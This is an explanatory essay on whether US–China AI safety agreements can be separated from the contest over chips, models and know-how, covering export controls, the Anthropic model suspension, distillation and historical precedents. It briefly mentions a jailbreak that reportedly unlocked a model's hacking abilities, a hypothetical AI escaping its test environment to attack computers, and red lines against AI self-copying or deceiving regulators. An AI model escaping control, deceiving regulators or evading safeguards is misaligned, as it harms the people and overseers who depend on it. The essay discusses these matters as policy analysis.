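# Can US–China cooperation on AI safety be separated from the contest over chips and models?

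## What is in dispute, and what would a safety agreement cover?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips' computing power in other countries. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. He told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

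The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence. Each sees the technology as a source of military and economic power, and each has said publicly that it is dangerous enough to need rules. But those rules might have to govern chips, models and technical knowledge, which Washington is trying to keep from Beijing. Bessent's remark implies that safety talks can proceed alongside this contest. So far there is little evidence for that. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI). China's own account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Two days before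 the presidents met, Beijing had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. To train one, a developer feeds text and other data to a very large network of adjustable numbers, and computers change the numbers slightly after each wrong prediction until the predictions improve. The numbers left at the end are the model's weights. US regulators in 2025 defined a weight as a numerical parameter that helps "determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, provided they have the hardware. Some developers publish these files for anyone to download and modify, and such models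 are called open-weight.

Work on a model continues after that first training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements come increasingly from "post-training", which means refining a trained model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. More computing power in the initial run still helps too. So compute, the usual word for the computing power used to train and run AI models, matters at every stage.

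Compute comes from specialised chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. No country makes the best ones alone. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC manufactures the most advanced in Taiwan. South Korean firms dominate the advanced memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML and several Japanese suppliers provide machines and materials, and American firms such as Cadence sell the design software. China is strongest further up the supply chain. It is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data cited in *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard.

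China also makes its own AI chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026. That figure shows China's move away from foreign suppliers, but it is weak evidence about the quality of Chinese chips, since US rules keep out the best foreign chips and Beijing discourages companies from buying some of the rest.

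The companies that trained the models hold the weights: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek and others in China. Know-how is harder to locate. It includes the choice of data, the settings for a training run, the post-training methods, and the skill of keeping thousands of chips working together. Engineers carry much of it in their heads, and it spreads through papers, published code and job changes. A rival can also recover some of it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

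These ingredients partly substitute for one another. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had given slower chip-to-chip connections so that it could still sell them to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay opposing the US controls, says DeepSeek's models show that Chinese firms can develop advanced AI despite them. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who argued that DeepSeek might come closer to the American leaders if it had as much compute as it wanted. These claims can both be right, because good know-how gets more out of a limited stock of chips, and a larger stock would still help.

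### What export controls do, and what they have covered since 2022

Export controls are government licensing rules that restrict who may receive goods, software or technology. The main American statute for chips is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items and decides on licences. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the destination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS can judge each application on its merits or begin from a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective ban. A separate Entity List imposes licence requirements on exports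 to named organisations. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also require a licence for certain chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment.

The current series of controls began in October 2022, when BIS restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, and in October 2023 BIS restricted those too. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and listed 140 more Chinese and China-linked entities. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 proposed a worldwide licensing system and a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also required a licence for Nvidia's H20, then in August 2025 approved sales to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.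 In January 2026 it opened case-by-case review for the stronger H200, alongside a 25 percent tariff. The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again by targeting remote access, in which users rent computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the same rule formally removed the control on model weights, and describes the longer trend as expansion "in fits and starts".

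American policy restricts chips more than the other two ingredients. Its stated purpose has two parts, which are easily confused. In a 2024 notice, BIS described the controls as aimed at chips "critical for military advantage". The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) also recalls the phrase "as large of a lead as possible" from the time, and a lead covers civilian AI as well. The difference matters for any safety agreement because, if military use were the only worry, credible assurances about who uses the chips, and for what, might in principle justify looser controls. But if the aim is to stay ahead, even a peaceful Chinese model at the frontier is a problem for Washington.

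Export controls are one instrument of decoupling, the deliberate reduction of technological and economic dependence between two countries. Both sides also use other measures. Washington has restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chips. Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 after the US approved it for sale, and it has capped purchases of the H200. Self-reliance in chips was Chinese policy long before 2022, but *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls sped it up.

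### What an agreement might contain

The term "AI safety agreement" can mean very different things, which are easiest to tell apart when ranked by how much each government would have to reveal or give up.

The least demanding kind of safety agreement is a shared statement of principle. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways nobody can reliably stop or correct). In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is also a statement of principle, wider in scope but with less in writing so far.

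A safety agreement would also cover incident reporting. If an AI system escaped its test environment and began attacking outside computers, the government concerned would tell the other what had happened, so that nobody mistook an accident for a deliberate attack. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel needs named officials, a shared definition of an incident, and some willingness to admit embarrassing failures, but neither side has to hand over a model.

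Sharing test methods requires more cooperation. Developers and government institutes test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The two countries could exchange these procedures or agree on common ones, and each could run them on its own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reliable testing before release has become harder, so a method that works would be useful to both. Sharing it might also reveal something about how to build a stronger model, though that probably varies from test to test.

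An agreement could also set duties for handling dangerous models, such as guarding their weights against theft by criminals or testing a model before publishing its weights. These duties would begin to govern the contested technology itself, which one rival tries to deny the other.

The most far-reaching agreements would limit training. Scientists from both countries have discussed "red lines", and the Beijing Statement from their unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety lists several, including AI systems copying themselves autonomously or deceiving regulators. These red lines forbid behaviours, whereas a cap restricts an input, for instance by forbidding any training run above a set amount of compute until the developer has passed agreed tests. To trust a cap, each side would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has and how it uses them. A cap that counted only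 the initial run would also miss the gains that now come from post-training.

The US and China have some common ground on AI risks to build on. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They looked for passages about particular risks and approaches to governance and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Every major category of risk except privacy showed at least moderate overlap, and the need for transparency towards users was among the strongest areas of overlap. But the documents date from mid-2024 or earlier, before the Trump administration revoked the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. The researchers also settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently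 they had coded the texts. Even where the two governments describe a risk in the same words, they may not be willing to restrain themselves to reduce it.

### Choosing to link the issues, and being unable to separate them

Linkage means making agreement or cooperation on one issue depend on another. A tenant who refuses to sign a new lease until the landlord mends the boiler is using linkage. Compartmentalization means keeping cooperation on one issue going whatever happens on others. Divorced parents who are fighting in court over the house but still collect the children from school on their agreed days are compartmentalizing.

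Washington and Beijing have sometimes linked export controls to other issues and sometimes kept them separate. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. At the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to the removal of chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials, who give only the American side. In September 2026, according to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, nobody raised export controls in the AI talks.

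These episodes show whether the governments choose to link the issues, a choice a leader can reverse overnight. A separate question is whether the issues overlap in substance, so that an agreement on one would have to regulate the other whatever the negotiators prefer. If the divorced parents are fighting over their only car and need a car for the school run, they can't arrange the school run without deciding who gets the car, however polite they are.

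Whether governments link AI safety to chips in negotiations is a separate question from whether a safety agreement would itself involve chips. In Geneva, if the American account is right, China linked talks about risk to chips, although such talks don't require any change in chip policy. A cap on training compute, by contrast, would involve chips even if diplomats left export controls off the agenda, because their inspectors would have to count the chips that those controls restrict.

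History gives some reason to take the overlap seriously. According to the Cairo Review essay, researchers worried about AI safety helped to popularise the idea of governing AI through its hardware, as a way to prevent misuse by anyone, and Washington only later applied the idea to China in particular. The US has also relied on the same proxy for a model's capabilities, the compute used to train it, to decide which models needed watching and which ones China should not have. The Diffusion Rule singled out powerful models this way, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already adopted the same proxy.

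The essay goes further, claiming that US policy on China has blocked any international regime for AI safety and will continue to. That now looks too strong, because in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and an incident channel with most export controls still in place. But those are light commitments, and neither requires anyone to count chips. The quiet on export controls that month is good evidence that negotiators can leave the subject alone when the agenda is small, but very little evidence of whether they could if the agenda included limits on training.

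## Why might AI be harder to separate than other shared risks?

Rivals have shared dangers before. A ban on nuclear tests restricts explosions, which seismographs in other countries can often pick up, and during the Cold War neither Washington nor Moscow was hoping to buy warheads from the other. A climate target counts tonnes of carbon dioxide and leaves each government to choose how to cut them, so two countries can agree on a number while they fight over solar panels. With AI, the dangerous thing and the disputed thing may be the same thing. The argument that nobody can pull them apart goes like this:

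- A serious agreement on AI risk has to limit or inspect chips, models or know-how.
- Chips, models and know-how are all things that one side denies the other.
- So every term in a safety agreement shifts power from one side to the other.

Each step is partly true, and how far it holds differs a good deal between chips, models and know-how.

### Does a serious agreement have to limit or inspect anything?

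An AI system is dangerous mostly because of what it can do, and that depends on the chips, weights and skill behind it. An agreement to limit dangerous capabilities without examining how anyone builds them would rest on trust, which these two governments lack. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls, expects safety agreements to put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote him to disagree with him in their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

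One proposal would involve no negotiation. Technical officials from both countries would meet regularly to compare how they test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Each government would adopt whatever it found useful without waiting for the other. Its precedent is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

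Safety cooperation can be separated from the contest where each government's own interest is reason enough to act. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants its own companies' models to help a terrorist group make a pathogen, so each benefits from a better test for that danger whatever the other does. Separation doesn't work where a government would fall behind its rival by holding back alone, as when it would have to delay a model that its companies and army both want. MacCarthy and Schonander manage the separation partly by setting modest goals, ruling out a binding treaty and even shared norms.

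The premise is too broad, because a duty to report incidents binds a government and covers only information. But an agreement meant to make either side forgo a capability it would otherwise build seems to need limits or inspections, and those have to apply to something physical or to a file.

### Chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company generally could not import Nvidia's best chips, but it could often rent them abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November rule changes this by continuing to apply to the chips after they are sold.

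A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows or has reason to know that the centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group. Data centres that pool their work count as one.

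The customer checks are the most intrusive part. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the supplier must obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that later takes on such customers at sufficient scale needs a licence, and centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

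The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

These terms only partly amount to denial. BIS will review the new applications case by case, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that it hasn't said what factors it will weigh. Direct sales to China still face a presumption of denial, except for some weaker chips. For those, the January 2026 conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped for use in the United States. They also require the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. These conditions are closer to rationing than to a ban, and the US government can adjust them.

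A safety agreement would regulate the same hardware as the export controls, but by different criteria. The November rule sorts users by where their parent company has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese firm that rents 800 top chips in Europe to design batteries but not an American laboratory training the most capable model in history. A cap on training would have to cover that laboratory, and it would also have to count Huawei's chips inside China, which US licences don't reach. BIS made one exception based on use, for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, but the distinction between recommending and generating has little to do with how dangerous a system is.

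Perhaps the two regimes could be separated by size, with safety rules applying only to the largest training runs. The November threshold allows a rough test. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip of 2022, peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip | about 760 H100s |
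| 760 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second | 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second |
| Running at peak for 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) | 5.8 × 10^24 operations |
| At 35 percent of peak, a plausible rate for real training | about 2 × 10^24 operations |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar chip count, about 750, which it takes from TechCrunch. Some frontier AI laws, including California's 2025 law, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company with access to 760 H100s could do about a fiftieth of that computation in 90 days. Reaching the threshold would take it about twelve years, or 90 days with about 37,000 chips. Better utilization or lower-precision arithmetic could change these estimates by a factor of two or three, but the company would still be far below the threshold after 90 days.

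Clusters of roughly 760 to 37,000 chips fall under export controls but would not fall under a safety rule set at 10^26 operations. Washington could loosen or tighten the controls on these clusters without affecting an agreement about giant training runs. This partly separates the two issues and keeps many ordinary commercial customers out of the safety question, but the two issues still overlap for the largest clusters, which matter most. Any rented cluster abroad that could take a Chinese company past 10^26 operations in a few months is also far over the export threshold, so a safety agreement about such clusters would cover hardware that the company could use only with an American licence.

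The size test also depends on training compute being a good sign of danger. The 10^26 figure counts total computation, while TPP measures capacity at any moment. 760 chips, too few to ever train a frontier model from scratch, could still run many copies of one trained by someone else and do a fair amount of post-training. If regulators lowered the safety threshold to catch such uses, it would move towards the export threshold, which WilmerHale calls "notably low", less than half of what the Biden-era Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship without a licence as a small order.

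### Models

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. It gave a restricted group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described as the "net effect" of the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

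A safety problem triggered the export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to officials, experts at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. The officials also accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns. Anthropic answered that the technique it had seen was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Both sides had reputations to protect, and no published test settles how serious the flaw was.

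Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the two models no longer needed an export licence. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander described Mythos 5 as still restricted to approved US users. Both accounts could be right if the remaining limit comes from an understanding with Anthropic instead of a licence requirement.

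Lutnick's conditions of finding flaws, agreeing on procedures and reporting incidents look much like those an international safety agreement might include. He got an American company to accept them by using a tool meant to keep technology from foreigners. The order barred Britons and Canadians as strictly as Chinese citizens, so it was poorly suited to the contest with China, although Sobhan reports that the administration was more broadly worried about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere.

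The claim of denial is only partly right for models. The United States no longer has a general licence rule for model weights, and much of the denial comes from companies. Anthropic bars users in China. After an earlier Mythos model found unknown flaws in widely used software, the company set up a programme to help organisations repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and chief executive Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. The argument that safety can't be separated from the contest is most convincing here, because the software repairs came from using the contested model itself. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese access might help with defence, but they want it kept off the agenda because they consider it politically impossible.

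China has less to deny the United States, since most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and American companies use them widely. Instead, each government often tries to keep its own people from using the other country's models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, and that the Pentagon bans Chinese models from its systems. He also sees China moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

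MacCarthy concludes from these mutual bans that safety work could reduce the rivalry. If a neutral body wrote tests for hacking, bioweapons and loss of control, and accredited auditors applied them to every model, a certificate could reassure each country about the other's products and keep the market open. But his plan for enforcing this on open-weight models is a problem, because American hosting sites would refuse foreign models that lack a US safety certificate. Beijing could reasonably ask who wrote the tests, and whether a safe Chinese model might fail them because it was too cheap.

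### Know-how

Know-how can cross borders without customs officers seeing it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting its models' abilities on an "industrial scale" through distillation, that is, by training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

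The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies it accuses. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the accusation has to rest on the false identities and on how the accounts behaved together. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which laboratories apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) pointed to the blurred line between the alleged theft and standard industry practice. Anthropic objects to the use of its outputs without permission, against its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. The complaint therefore concerns a private company's rules at least as much as export law.

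Training methods are harder to deny to a rival than chips, but they may also be easier to leave out of a safety agreement. A procedure for testing whether a model helps with pathogens can be useful without the recipe for training a better model. Safety and competition do overlap, however, when one model is distilled from another, meaning it is trained on the other's outputs. A model distilled from Claude could acquire its skill at finding software flaws without its tendency to refuse to exploit them, so stopping distillation serves safety as well as Anthropic's lead. If American negotiators proposed a joint rule against distillation on safety grounds, their reason would be valid, but their Chinese counterparts would also be right to see the rule as a demand to stop catching up.

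### Does every safety term shift the balance of power?

Suppose that an agreement does restrict something contested. It still follows only with some help that one side gains on the other, or that governments would refuse the agreement for that reason. The usual source for this step is the political scientist Joseph Grieco. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) he argued that states care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, because no higher authority protects them if a stronger rival turns on them. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

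U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap between them. Take a deal that brings one country 3 and its rival 5, where refusing brings both nothing. If k is 0.5, the country values the deal at 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 and signs. If k is 2, it values the deal at 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and walks away from an agreement that would have left it better off in absolute terms.

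Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be high when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when security is at stake, and when gains convert easily into power. Advanced AI seems to meet all three conditions. On the day Commerce withdrew the Anthropic order, the director of the CIA compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons. Officials who believe that will mind even a small gap.

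Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this logic quickly loses force as the number of states grows. With many players, a state that refuses a good deal because one partner would gain slightly more falls behind the states that make deals. His argument is strong for trade among dozens of countries but weaker for frontier AI. Snidal allowed that relative gains can block cooperation between two dominant rivals who care about them intensely, and frontier AI comes close to that case. But even between two states, a large enough common benefit can outweigh the gap in gains. In the example above, if both gains rose by 10, the country with k at 2 would value the deal at 9 and sign.

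Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models states that care only about their own absolute welfare, but a rival can use what it gains today to attack later. Whether this threat prevents cooperation depends on how destructive war would be. If the damage would be low enough to make war a real option, the state that falls behind may lose everything it gained from cooperating, so it refuses. If war would be ruinous for both, a gap in gains is much less threatening and cooperation can survive.

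Powell's version seems the most useful for AI because it focuses on weapons rather than on what states want. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals, which make war ruinous and should leave room for agreements with uneven gains. The inseparability argument therefore holds only if AI changes this, for example by letting one side disable the other's forces or infrastructure without suffering heavy damage in return. People who expect that will see a threat in almost any term of an agreement that narrows or widens the lead, while those who expect AI to matter mainly through economic growth have much less reason to.

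Even so, "every" is too strong. An agreement to telephone each other after an accident gives neither side much advantage over the other. It isn't clear who would benefit from a training cap, which would stop the leader from pulling further ahead but could also prevent the follower from overtaking. This uncertainty can make a deal easier if each side thinks it might come out ahead, or harder if each fears the worst.

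### Shared subjects, shared instruments and chosen links

Much of the disagreement about separating AI safety from the contest over chips and models comes from treating three different connections between them as one. When a safety measure covers the same subject as the contest, as a cap on training compute does, negotiators have to choose other terms or find a part of that subject, such as training runs above a certain size, where both governments want the same rule.

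The same policy tool can serve both AI safety and the contest over chips and models. The clearest case is the June order, in which Commerce responded to a flaw in a model's safeguards with an export control. Licences and customer checks could also serve both purposes, because a data centre's record of who is training what is as useful to a safety inspector as to a BIS official. So could location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips to confirm their location, in order to catch smuggling. An inspector counting chips under a training cap would want the same data. Using one tool for both purposes saves effort, but it gives the other side good reason to be suspicious. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure over its open-weight models in safety talks as a "backdoor" restraint on its competitiveness.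 A partial remedy is to give the safety work its own legal powers and staff, and to bar that staff from passing what they learn to the licensing office, but this would work only if the other government could be persuaded that the barrier is real.

Governments can choose to link issues that don't overlap. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. Magnets and chips have little technical connection, but the two governments linked them because each had something the other needed. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that, when the November rule came out, the Chinese foreign ministry said it went against "common understandings" between the two sides. Beijing could have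 chosen to respond in the AI talks. Such links are also easy to make because some of the same officials work on both issues. BIS says its rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the Treasury secretary announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

This kind of link can threaten even an agreement that covers different subjects and uses different policy tools from the chip dispute. An incident channel is easy to separate from the dispute in substance, but on most days a government that wants to show displeasure loses little by leaving it unanswered.

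## Have rivals regulated a contested technology before?

If AI safety can't be separated from the rivalry because the dangerous technology is also the disputed one, then earlier agreements between rivals should have covered undisputed technologies. Some did, but "disputed" can mean at least three things. A technology can be central to the military rivalry between two countries. One country can try to deny it to the other, which is the usual meaning of a contested technology. Or private firms can sell it for general use, so that every restriction loses some firm ordinary business. Nuclear warheads are military but not sold to the public, solar panels are sold to the public but not military, and advanced AI chips are military, denied and commercial.

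### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty, available from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (*Partial Test Ban Treaty*, 1963), bans its parties from carrying out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, whether for weapons or for peaceful purposes. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border.

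Negotiators limited the 1963 test ban to explosions they could detect. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, told senators that the treaty "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". Wind carries radioactive dust from an atmospheric explosion across borders, where aircraft can collect it. American planes discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949. According to the National Security Archive, Western and Soviet-bloc experts who met in 1958 concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

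Underground tests were harder to verify because a seismograph often can't tell a bomb from an earthquake. In earlier remarks archived by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy explained that only a scientific team drilling at the site could settle the matter. Moscow objected to inspectors and control posts on its territory. The negotiators left underground testing out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors. NTI notes that the treaty has no international verification and that each party monitors the others by its own technical means.

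The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963, although nuclear weapons were as central to their military rivalry as any technology has been. Kennedy argued to the Senate that the limits wouldn't change who was ahead. He said that tests by both countries since 1959 had not substantially altered the strategic balance, and that nothing the Soviets could learn by cheating would stop American forces from surviving an attack and striking back. He also promised that the weapons laboratories would keep working and testing underground. He was trying to win support for the treaty, so his confidence should be discounted somewhat, but both countries did carry out most of their tests after 1963.

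This fits Robert Powell's model, in which uneven gains matter less when war would be ruinous anyway. It also shows that before signing a limit on AI training, an American president would need to believe that a secret violation wouldn't upset the balance. Kennedy could say that about a secret Soviet nuclear test. It is much harder to say about a secret training run, because nobody knows how much military advantage a better model would bring.

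Kennedy also kept the test ban separate from other issues. His negotiators had instructions not to make it conditional on any other understanding. Khrushchev had suggested pairing it with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the ban went ahead without one. Meanwhile, Washington continued to embargo technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

Moscow and Washington both had hydrogen bombs by then, and the treaty restricted no warhead, factory or design, so neither was denying the other a technology. But China, which hadn't yet tested a bomb, felt that it was being denied one. Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud by which the existing nuclear powers protected their monopoly. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The two leading powers considered the rule neutral, while China saw it as a way to keep it behind. Beijing might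 see a cap on AI training in roughly the same way if the US proposed it while well ahead.

### Climate talks, Taiwan and solar panels

On 1 September 2021, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke by video link to the US climate envoy, John Kerry, who was in Tianjin for talks. American officials had described climate cooperation as an "oasis" in a bad relationship. Wang answered that the oasis was surrounded by desert and could soon become desert itself. According to The Japan Times, he said climate cooperation "cannot be separated" from overall US–China relations.

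American officials had been trying to separate climate from other disputes. Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing had told Congress in July that climate and human rights were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", as WTOP's *The US and China can't get along* recounts. The talks had therefore avoided reports of forced labour in the making of Chinese solar panels. Wang's conditions were much broader. Xinhua (2021) reported that he urged the US to stop viewing China as a threat and to cease "containing and suppressing" it around the world. A demand that broad is almost impossible to meet, but the government making it can declare it met whenever it likes.

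Alex Wang, a climate expert at UCLA, pointed out a weakness in the threat. He told The Japan Times that if China was cutting emissions for its own good, as its leaders had long said, tensions with Washington shouldn't slow it down. Cooperation also didn't stop straight away. Ten weeks after the warning, the two governments issued a joint climate declaration at the Glasgow summit.

The threat became real in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eight responses. Beijing cancelled three sets of military meetings and suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, crime, legal assistance and illegal migration. Climate change has no technical connection with Taiwan, but in *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022),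 a Chinese climate expert defended the decision on the grounds that any cooperation requires political trust. A less generous explanation is that Beijing chose areas where Washington wanted cooperation and where China could stop it with little harm to itself.

The break was fairly short. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2022 to resume the talks, and Kerry returned to Beijing the following July. Hong Kong Free Press reported that Wang called him an "old friend" but said again that climate cooperation depended on the overall relationship. The two countries published another joint climate statement in November 2023. American domestic politics caused a larger setback in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

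In 2022, a dispute over another issue interrupted cooperation on a technology that neither side was seriously denying the other. That technology has since become more contested. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 12 technologies for making solar equipment, citing national security, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026). The proposal would prohibit exports of methods for making silicon wafers no thicker than 70 micrometres and some newer types of cell. It would restrict exports of methods for making several cell types already in wide use. Singh (2026), in *China proposes ban on export of 12 solar manufacturing technologies*, notes that the proposal covers know-how and equipment but not finished panels, and is part of a review of 40 technologies that also includes AI.

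The United States mostly restricts imports in this field. In August 2026 Trump banned purchases of certain grid equipment from 24 countries, including China, citing the risk of cyberattack, according to PV Tech's *US Policy Focus*. The ban covers large batteries and the inverters that convert current from panels and batteries into a form the grid can use. *Tariffs Mount, Market Access Tightens*, by Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), puts the American tariff on Chinese solar cells under one trade law alone at 50 percent. Yet on 6 November Washington extended tariff exemptions for 14 types of Chinese solar-making equipment, including some whose export Beijing wants to control, according to SMM's *US Extends Tariff Exclusions, China Eyes Export Curbs*. American factories need the Chinese machines, much as Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's chips.

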